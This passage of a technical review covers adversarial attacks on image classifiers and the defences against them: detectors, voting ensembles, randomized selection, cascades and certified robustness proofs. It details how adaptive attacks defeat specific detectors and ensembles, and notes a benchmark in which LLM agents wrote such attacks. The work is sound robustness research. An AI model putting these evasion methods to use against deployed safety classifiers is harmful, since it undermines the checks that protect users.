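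- If a separate detector checks the image, the attacker can treat "adversarial" as one more label. Carlini and Wagner give it a logit of (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit, where a positive D means that the detector objects. With a largest logit of 10, the extra label gets 12 when D is 0.2 and wins, but gets 8 when D is −0.2 and loses. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong label then gets past the classifier and the detector together.
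- The attacker can also pick a normal image from another class and alter x until its activations in an inner layer match that image's. All the later layers, and any detector that uses them, then receive much the same values as they would from a normal image.

The linear case shows why mutants are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Suppose a clean image has a score of 3 and mutation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score. An attack on the original network alone can stop just past zero, where nearly half of the mutants change the label. To bring the label change rate down to 5.96%, the CIFAR-10 threshold for activation inverse, the attacker must push the score to −1.56, which takes a change 52% larger than reaching zero does. A rate of 1%, which the validator would almost always accept, takes a change 78% larger than reaching zero does. The attacker doesn't need the defender's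 exact mutants, because anyone with a copy of the network can make similar ones.

### Combining weak defences

Several different weak checks together might be harder to evade than one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations against an attacker with full knowledge of each.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the classifier's probabilities for the three versions differ too much. Reducing the colours should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few.

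The specialist ensemble for MNIST has 21 networks. One recognises all ten digits. The other 20 are specialists arranged in ten pairs, and each pair splits the digits between its two networks, so exactly one network in each pair can output any given digit. To get full agreement on a wrong digit, the attacker has to fool eleven networks at once, the general one and one from each pair.

The last combination adds three unrelated detectors to one CIFAR-10 classifier and rejects an image if any of them flags it. Two are neural networks trained to recognise attacks, and the third measures how typical the image's activations are in the classifier's last hidden layer.

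The table gives the average L2 length of the change that an attack needed.

| Defence | Data | Undefended network | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialist ensemble | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image, though He and colleagues tried only about 100 from each dataset. All eleven networks agreed on the attacker's digit each time. Feature squeezing even scored the attacked CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious than clean ones, with an average of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

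The specialists' figure probably overstates how much the vote added. The attack on them aimed for a randomly chosen digit, which usually takes a larger change than causing any wrong answer, and the figure without a defense appears to come from an attack that accepted any wrong digit. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 2.05 to reach a chosen digit on their own undefended MNIST network.

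Combining the squeezers gained little over using the better one alone. On MNIST, an attacker had to change an image by 3.86 to beat colour reduction alone, and by 23% more to beat the combination. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone needed a change of 0.945, which was more than the attack on the combination needed. The first attack probably missed smaller changes, because it ignored the rounding and relied on finding images that happened to survive it. The combination can hardly be easier to beat, since an image that passes the combined check should almost always fool the reduced-colour copy as well.

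The three detectors added so little to one another because attacks transferred between them. Images made to evade a neural detector also evaded the density detector 92% or 96% of the time, depending on which neural detector was targeted, so adding the density detector to either one hardly helped. The neural detectors caught more of the images made to evade each other, but still missed 43% and 51% of them.

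### Random copies of one network

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors with full knowledge of each. Five made the network no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which was the most similar to a vote among mutants, also resisted the most on CIFAR-10.

It runs an image through the same network about 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. If F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from one run, the uncertainty is

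U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. On MNIST, the detector rejected any input with U above 0.02.

The detector caught 75% of ordinary C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it by adding an "adversarial" label, as described above, but it still caught 60% of the images. The attack itself was at fault, because U depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c kept the two goals in balance.

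They then drew a set of dropout copies, kept it fixed, and summed the copies' margin losses. An image that fools enough fixed copies will probably fool a new one too. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, whereas the first attempt had made the defence look fairly strong.

However, the attack needed much larger changes. Their average L2 length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. They explain that fooling random copies is about as hard as making an image that also fools a separately trained network, which on CIFAR-10 takes a change about four times larger than usual.

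This also means the attacker gains little from knowing the exact network. The MNIST images fooled another network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and the rate rose to 98% when the changes to the images were 15% larger. Making new mutants for each input would not stop such an attack, because it is already designed to fool copies the attacker has not seen.

Mutants would probably force a smaller increase than dropout does, because copies that resemble the original more closely should be easier to fool along with it. Dropout usually switches off a large share of the neurons, while the mutants that Wang and colleagues used altered at most 5% of the network.

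Mutants can also make an attack stronger. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) attacks a network using the average of its gradient and those of a few mutants. The aim is to overcome gradient masking, where a network's own gradient gives little indication of how to fool it. This can happen when the network is nearly certain of its label. Small edits to the weights can produce copies with more useful gradients.

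The attacks used mutants made with the four operators from the mutant validator and neuron effect block, changing 1% to 4% of each layer. At a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network, using one mutant raised PGD's success rate by 32 percentage points, and using up to ten raised it by as much as 43. C&W's success rate fell by 9 points with one mutant but rose by up to 21 with more. Mutants that differed more from one another worked better.

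In a later paper also called *MUTEN*, Hu, Guo and colleagues used the method against four defences that mask gradients, including colour reduction and JPEG compression. PGD succeeded 82% to 96% of the time.

Neither paper tests a validator based on label changes, and the original mutant study didn't include an informed attacker. But MUTEN contains most of what is needed for such a test. The attacker would only have to require a margin on every mutant and then check the image against new mutants. The dropout results suggest this would work, but the attacker would have to change the image more.

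### Ensembles trained to differ

Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences published at leading conferences and defeated each one or greatly reduced its accuracy, even though the inventors of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Three of the defences were ensembles whose members were designed to differ.

ADP trains its members to agree on the right label but rank the wrong ones differently. Given a picture of a cat, one member might put "dog" second and another "truck". An attack that pushes all the members away from "cat" should then push them towards different labels.

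EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks. One stores numbers at full precision, and the other two round their weights and activations to as little as two bits. A small input change that affects one network might disappear in another's rounding.

The error-correcting ensemble gives each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and trains each member to predict one bit. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. If any two codewords differ in at least eight of their 16 bits, the ensemble still gives the right label when three members are wrong. The members also learn different tasks, since each divides the classes into two groups differently.

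All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets.

| Ensemble | Reported robust accuracy | Measured by Tramèr and colleagues | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | Too few steps |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | No attack adapted to the defence |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 | Numerically unstable gradients |

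The original test of ADP used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it the same way. That left no steps for correcting a wrong direction. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered it to 7%. The B&B attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves towards the original, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

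ADP did much better in the comparison by Li and colleagues, presumably because the ensemble members there were also adversarially trained. In the original version, the differences between the members gave no protection on their own.

Tramèr and colleagues used a very simple attack on EMPIR: they averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. The average can disagree with the majority vote, because an attacker only has to fool two members and the third can still give the right label a high probability. The researchers expected to need a better loss, but the average was enough.

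With the error-correcting ensemble, the code passed the members' outputs through a series of functions, including two logarithms, before computing the attack's loss, which made the gradients nearly useless. Removing the unnecessary functions and using the margin loss lowered the accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts per label, lowered it to below 5%.

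All three ensembles had to give an answer. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an exercise for the reader, a version of the error-correcting ensemble that rejects an image unless every bit matches a codeword. Requiring full agreement may not stop an attacker, since He and colleagues got all eleven applicable members of the specialist ensemble to agree on a wrong label.

### Picking one member at random

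A system can pick one ensemble member at random for each image instead of running them all. This takes no more computing time than a single network, and the attacker can't know which member the system will pick. An earlier system picked between two networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and one trained on images that fool the first. It appeared to be about 15 percentage points more robust than a single network.

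Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, attributed the apparent gain in robustness to the attack used to test it. Earlier tests used an attack that follows the gradient of the average loss over both members, the usual way to handle randomness. This attack can fail even against two linear classifiers.

Suppose an image lies at distance d from both members' decision boundaries, the shortest routes to them are at right angles, and the attacker can move the image by up to 1.2d. The attacker can go straight to either boundary, which fools that member and makes the system wrong half the time. A step of 1.2d along the average gradient, which points between the two routes, moves the image only 0.85d toward each boundary and fools neither member. If the two routes point in opposite directions, the gradients can cancel out and leave the image unchanged.

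Their own attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each member, it estimates the shortest step to the decision boundary, combines that step with the change so far, and keeps the result if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy under L∞ attacks.

| Data and budget | Single robust network | Random pair, average loss | Random pair, ARC |
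|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The random pair was less robust than its better member alone. It used the robust network about 90% of the time, and 90% of that network's 45.66% is 41.1%, so the other network contributed almost nothing under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy was to use the robust network every time.

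They also picked at random from three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the others, but none resisted attacks made for itself. Robust accuracy was 43.36% under the average-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC.

Random selection is much weaker than a vote when the members have different weaknesses, because an attacker who fools just one member defeats it some of the time. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which random selection can still help and proposes a way to train ensembles for it.

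### A vote inside one network

Researchers knew these failures well by 2024, but a new design still looked promising. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines predictions from several layers of a single network, using a small classifier attached to each of those layers. The network receives copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise and other random changes.

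A rule called CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred label gets zero.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each label, take the third-highest result across the layers, and choose the label with the largest one.

This should stop one or two misled layers from determining the answer with extreme scores. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72% without adversarial training. Attacks with no limit on how much they could change the image also turned blank images into recognisable pictures of the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness.

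In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system with the released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy as they added each technique.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
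| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker can search for images that fool this easier version, then use them against the real system. Those images worked better than images made by attacking the real system directly. They should have failed if CrossMax were the source of the robustness, so the result shows that CrossMax was mainly hiding useful gradients.

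With its default settings, AutoAttack overestimated this system's robustness by about 50 points on CIFAR-10. The recognisable pictures are also weak evidence of robustness, because although robust networks often produce them, networks that are easy to fool can too.

### Checking the attack

Zimmermann and colleagues devised the binarization test to help distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. It uses the defended network but plants adversarial examples that the tester knows are there:

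1. Replace the network's last layer with a new one that has only two labels.
2. For a test image, pick an altered version within the budget. Train the new layer to give the original one label and the altered version the other.
3. Run the attack on the original image.
4. Repeat this for many images and count how often the attack finds a change that switches the label.

Since a successful change always exists, any failure means the attack missed it. The tester has to set up the new layer so that random guessing rarely finds a planted example, or the test would be too easy. The original attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time, so the robust accuracy measured with it was unreliable even before anyone had built a better attack.

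A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It shows that the attack can find the planted examples, but the real ones may be harder to find.

Simpler checks would have exposed several of the problems above:

- Raise the budget until the defence has to fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image plain grey, so a ten-class network should do no better than guessing. The error-correcting ensemble still appeared to be nearly 40% accurate there.
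- Add steps and random starts until the accuracy stops falling.
- Compare related attacks. BIM did better than PGD against ADP, which is odd because they differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. It was a sign that the attacks had not run for long enough.
- Attack a simplified version of the defence as well, and see whether the images transfer.

The first version of the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug in its attack. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's changes from the previous one's result instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than allowed. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the defence.

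### What still makes the attack harder

Most of these results show that an attack is possible, but the attacker may have to change the input more to make it work. The early studies looked for the smallest change that worked and judged whether a person would notice it. Some of the same defences would look stronger under a fixed limit on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed was 0.601 for feature squeezing and 1.1 for dropout copies. Both are above the common L2 limit of 0.5, so many of those attacks would count as failures. However, better searches might find smaller changes that work, and a real attacker may be willing to exceed the limit.

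Keeping the network's exact weights secret didn't protect the dropout detector, because the attacker could train a similar network. Secrecy can help more when the secret determines how each member responds, as with the hidden label reassignments in n-ML.

Making the members more independent has had better results. In the earlier error-correcting ensemble, groups of four members shared most of their layers to save computing time. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) gave every member its own layers and removed the functions that had hidden the gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for 16 members at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

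| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, soft vote | 90.9% | under 1% |
| Codes, groups of four share layers | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Codes, pairs share layers | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Codes, separate members | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Codes, separate members, adversarial training of the whole ensemble | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Codes, separate members, adversarial training of each member | 80.7% | 41.6% |

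Separate members helped because fewer of them failed together. Attacks on the shared-layer version tended to flip about eight bits, enough to match another class's codeword exactly. With separate members, attacks often flipped only about four bits, the minimum needed to change the label.

The last two rows differ in whether the training images attack the whole ensemble or each member separately. An attack on the whole ensemble needs to fool only four of the 16 members, so the others learn little from it. Separate attacks give every member images that exploit its own weaknesses.

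Accuracy fell to about zero when Philippon and Gagné raised the attack budget to 0.08, as expected if the gradients are usable. But they attacked the combined score, and an attack that concentrated on the four easiest bits might be stronger. At its best trade-off with clean accuracy, the ensemble was also less robust than the single PGD-trained network in the voting study by Devvrit and colleagues, which scored 46.94% under AutoAttack. The designs are too different for an exact comparison, but it is not clear that 16 small networks are a better choice than one robust network.

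*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector whose second model is trained specifically to counter an informed attacker. A fixed classifier chooses the label, and the second model, called the verifier, judges it. The suspicion score is one minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's label, the same score that Han and colleagues used. During training, the system repeatedly creates images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, then teaches the verifier their correct labels.

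The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. Each detector wrongly rejected about 5% of clean images, and each attack targeted the detector it was tested against. The older detectors use the classifier's confidence or internal activations.

| Data | New verifier, L∞ of 8/255 | New verifier, L2 of 3.0 | Best older detector, L∞ of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
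| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

Nearly all of the verifier's resistance to adaptive attacks came from training against them. Without that training, it missed 99.8% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The trained verifier is still far from secure and did poorly against L2 attacks on two of the datasets. The L2 budget is very large for small images, though, since the L∞ budget allows an L2 change of only 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The original STL-10 images are 96 pixels square, so the same L2 budget allows less change per pixel, which may explain why the verifier did better on that dataset.

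The attacker also needs the skill to adapt an attack to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this work couldn't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it by giving agents a defence's paper and code and requiring them to write a program that produced successful adversarial examples.

One agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as clear teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations in ordinary research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. The untidy code seems to have caused much of the difficulty, since the exercises were also based on published defences. Those results date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks. A defender should therefore not count on adaptive attacks remaining specialist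 work.

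## What can be proved about a vote

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a proof covers every change within the budget, including changes that no attack has tried. The results for votes are one general limit on how much rejecting inputs can help, and several guarantees that hold for small budgets or small networks.

### What the right to reject is worth

A vote with an agreement threshold is a kind of detector, because it either labels an input or rejects it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector can withstand at most twice the attack budget that a classifier with no option to reject can, if computing time doesn't matter. This advantage is smaller than one might expect, since rejecting an attacked image looks much easier than labelling it correctly.

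Call a detector D robust at an image x, with budget ε, if it gives x the correct label y and either rejects every altered image within ε of x or labels it y. Tramèr uses D to build a classifier that always answers. Given an input z, the classifier does the following:

1. Run D on z. If D gives a label, output that label.
2. If D rejects z, search all the points within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and output D's label for that point.
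3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

If D is robust at x with budget ε, this classifier gives the correct label at every point z within ε/2 of x. There are two cases:

- D accepts z. Since z is within ε of x, the only label D can give it is y.
- D rejects z. The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and D accepts x. Whatever point the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the point is at most ε from x. D accepted it, so its label is y.

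A detector that is robust on 80% of images with a budget of 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 80% with a budget of 4/255. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is slow because it has to run the search for every rejected input. With a budget of 4/255 on either side, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, which makes about 10^2,931 candidates. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted points. The classifier needs no extra training or data, since it uses the finished detector.

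None of this rules out good detectors. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers are presumably possible, and the proof allows a detector that is equally good at twice the budget. The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps together never cover more distance than the sum of their lengths. Printed patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't satisfy this requirement, so the result doesn't apply to defences like AdROD.

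Tramèr also proved the converse. Suppose a detector accepts a classifier's label for an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of that input. Suppose also that the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and that an attacker finds a point z within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives the wrong label to every point within ε/2 of z and the right label to every point within ε/2 of x. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels, which is impossible.

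This is essentially the validator that Liu and colleagues built with a verifier. Their threshold of 0.010 accepted 97% of correctly labelled MNIST images. The argument shows that no image within 0.020 of any of these can be accepted with a wrong label, even if the attacker knows exactly how the check works and aims for a large robustness radius. This guarantee covers only small changes, since tests on MNIST often allow changes of 0.3.

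### Checking what detectors have claimed

The reduction is most useful for judging whether a claim about a detector is believable. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so Tramèr translated the results of 14 published detectors into the classifiers they imply. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known for the same data and budget.

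One was a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the underlying network mislabelled 5% of clean images. The detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. Even if these failures all fall on different images, the system is robust on at least

100% − 5% − 20% − 19% = 56%

of them. That implies a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of 56% at a budget of 2.0, where the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The same team's MNIST detector had a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could simply replace a 3 with somebody else's 8.

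The table adds the dropout-and-density detector of Feinman and colleagues, feature squeezing, and detectors by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
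| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the attacks used to test them were too weak. The second is much more likely, since most of the tests used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. The detector of Roth and colleagues passed the check because its claim implied nothing remarkable, but passing doesn't show that the claim is true.

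Tramèr doubts that a slow classifier would be more robust than a fast one, because a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does worse on new ones. This is a judgement about plausibility, and the detectors' implied accuracies exceed those of the best classifiers by very different margins. One ImageNet detector is among the twelve because its results implied 7% robust accuracy, when the best classifier had 5%.

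Classifiers have improved since then, but they still fall short of some of the claims. Two of the CIFAR-10 detectors implied robust accuracies of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The label change rates from the mutant study can't be checked this way, because its attacks had no common budget.

Certified systems, whose robustness is proven, closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compared a classifier that had a certified accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255 to a detector that had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%.

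### When a majority is certain to hold

Suppose more than half the members of an ensemble give the correct label at every point within the budget. The correct label then gets more than half the votes on any image altered within that budget, so the hard vote is also robust.

The proof doesn't assume that the members' errors are independent, which matters because an attacker chooses the input. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as it gains members, if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Maloyan (2026) notes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that this theorem doesn't by itself establish robustness.

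With an agreement threshold, it takes fewer robust members to keep out wrong answers than to guarantee right ones. A wrong label needs as many votes as the threshold, and only the members that aren't robust can supply them. For five members:

| Members that must agree | Robust members needed to rule out a wrong answer | Robust members needed to guarantee the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
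| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

A soft vote has no such guarantee, since two members that are nearly certain of a wrong label can outweigh three hesitant ones.

A robust majority is enough to guarantee a correct vote, but it isn't necessary. In the earlier example with three models, an attacker could fool each model separately, but the vote was still always right as long as no permitted change fooled two at once.

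Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, turned the majority argument into a certificate that a system can compute at run time. Each member gives a label and reports whether its own verifier could prove that label stable. In the worst case, every member without such a proof switches to the same rival label. The vote is therefore stable if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

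A vote can be certified without a majority. Suppose two of five members are certified for "cat" and the other three are certified for "dog", "frog" and "ship", one each. No member is uncertified and no other label has more than one vote, so 2 > 0 + 1 and "cat" is safe. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and the label may still be wrong.

How much a vote gains depends on which images its members are robust on. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members that are each robust on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two of them are robust on each of the first 75 images, the vote's certified accuracy is 75%, meaning that 75% of the images have a correct label and a proof that the label is stable. If instead all three are robust on the same 25 images and each is the only robust member on another 25, the vote's certified accuracy is 25%.

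In all eight settings they tried, the sound vote had lower certified accuracy than the best single network. They trained groups of three networks that differed only in the random choices made during training, using a method by Wong and colleagues that makes networks easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, the best network's certified accuracy was 46.43% and the vote's was 43.48%. Networks this similar are robust on mostly the same images. The certificate also doesn't count images where two members fail only at different points within the budget, and such images probably account for much of the measured gain from voting among robust models.

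### Certifying the members together

A verifier can account for members failing on different inputs only if it examines the members together. Jonas and Evans (2020) did this in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* for a vote that rejects an input unless all members agree. They call this vote robust at an image if no change within the budget makes every member output the same wrong label.

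One robust member is enough to guarantee this, but the requirement is stricter than necessary. Jonas and Evans found a better test by averaging the members' scores. If a verifier proves that the correct label has the highest average score everywhere within the budget, the members can't all agree on a wrong label there, because that label would score higher than the correct one in every member and therefore on average. Since averaging is a linear step, an existing verifier can treat the whole ensemble as one large network.

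Each MNIST network was trained to recognise all ten digits but specialises in resisting attacks on some of them. When there are ten networks, each protects one digit. The L∞ perturbation budget was 0.1.

| Networks | Certified: one member robust | Certified: average robust | Clean images rejected | Clean images accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, protecting all digits | 72.7% | – | – | 5.0% |
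| Two, even and odd digits | 74.7% | 75.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Five, two digits each | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% | 0.1% |

The last two columns show the rejections and wrong labels from the unanimous vote, except in the first row, where a single network labels every input.

Joint certification added between 0.2 and 1.2 points to the simpler test in these ensembles. Most of the improvement came from specialisation, because each digit has one member that resists attacks on it well. A majority vote can't use this specialisation. When Jonas and Evans counted robust members in ensembles of five networks, they could certify almost no images for a majority, as expected when only one of the five protects each digit.

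The experiment also started from a weak baseline. Mangal and colleagues used single networks from Wong and colleagues that had certified accuracies of about 95% on MNIST at the same budget, ten percentage points higher than the ensemble of ten. The experiment shows that requiring unanimity can improve on a particular way of training, but not that using ten networks is the best way to obtain a certificate.

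### Choosing members with a verifier

Verifying a whole ensemble quickly becomes too slow, because the time can grow exponentially with the size of the combined network. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines the members two at a time and uses the results to choose which networks to combine.

The method starts from images that all the networks label correctly. For each image and each pair of networks, a verifier looks for a single change within the budget that makes both networks mislabel the image. The pair's mutual error score is the share of images for which such a change exists. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the other members. If a network's mutual error scores with the other four members are 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%, its uniqueness score is 90%. The method replaces a low-scoring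 member with a spare network that scores higher, and repeats this until no replacement helps.

In the MNIST experiment, the team trained ten networks with 30 hidden neurons each and combined five of them by averaging their outputs. At a budget of 0.02, the two least unique members had uniqueness scores of 88.4% and 88.6%. A spare network scored 98.9% against the other ensemble, and replacing either of those two members with it made the ensemble more robust on 200 random test images. Replacing the most unique members of the second ensemble with a less unique network made that ensemble less robust. The changes barely affected clean accuracy.

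Even with networks this small, 35% of the queries about all five MNIST networks timed out after 24 hours, compared with about 1% of the queries about pairs. Gradient attacks took only seconds but missed many shared errors. Across MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, the verifier found 49,978 shared errors and the best of three attacks found 27,703. On MNIST alone, that attack found only a third as many as the verifier. All three attacks were variants of FGSM, so a stronger search would presumably have found more.

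Amir and colleagues' procedure guarantees fewer shared errors only on the images used for scoring, and all 200 of those in the MNIST experiment showed the digit 0. But the same queries could certify a hard vote among three networks. The vote is robust at an image if the verifier proves that no two networks can be wrong at the same point. That would take three proofs for each input, so it's practical only for very small networks.

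### How sound certificates can add up to a false one

A cascade combines certified networks using less computation. It runs them in a fixed order and outputs the label of the first one that can certify its own answer. If none can, it outputs the last network's label without a certificate. Wong and colleagues introduced this design in 2018, and it appeared to raise certified accuracy considerably.

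Mangal and colleagues proved that the certificate is false with a two-network counterexample. In a numerical version, images are points on a line and the budget is 1. Both models output "dog" above a boundary and "cat" below it. The boundary is −0.5 for Model 1 and 1.5 for Model 2. Each model can certify its label if the image is more than 1 from its own boundary.

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
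|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | "dog", 0.5 from the boundary, not certified | "cat", 1.5 from the boundary, certified | "cat", certified |
| At 0.8 | "dog", 1.3 from the boundary, certified | "cat", 0.7 from the boundary, not certified | "dog", certified |

Neither model changes its label between the two images, so both certificates are correct. The cascade changes its label because it switches from one model to the other, and no certificate covers the switch. A uniform vote avoids this mistake by issuing no certificate at 0, where the one certified vote for "cat" does not outnumber the one uncertified vote.

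Mangal and colleagues then attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. Their attack looks for a nearby image where the earlier networks can't certify their labels and a later one certifies a different label. The table gives the results for four of the L∞ cascades.

| Data and budget | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
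| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

Under attack, accuracy fell sharply for the MNIST cascades but only by a few points for the CIFAR-10 ones. The paper states that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the best single network's certified accuracy, but its results show this in only 7 of 15 settings, all on MNIST. Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are only upper bounds, and the attack found certified images with a nearby adversarial example in every setting. Any system in which the input determines which member answers needs a proof that covers that selection.

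Sound voting did not help these networks. Wong and colleagues had trained each network in a cascade only on the images that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so the members were rarely robust on the same image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a uniform vote among them had a certified accuracy of 18.58%. When Mangal and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the weights, a single network usually received over 99% of the weight.

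### A vote over noisy copies of the input

The guarantees so far need a verifier for each network, which limits them to small networks. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size because it needs only the network's labels. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, has one network label them all, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must move the input to change that label.

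The noise on each pixel value is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B an upper limit for any other label. No change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

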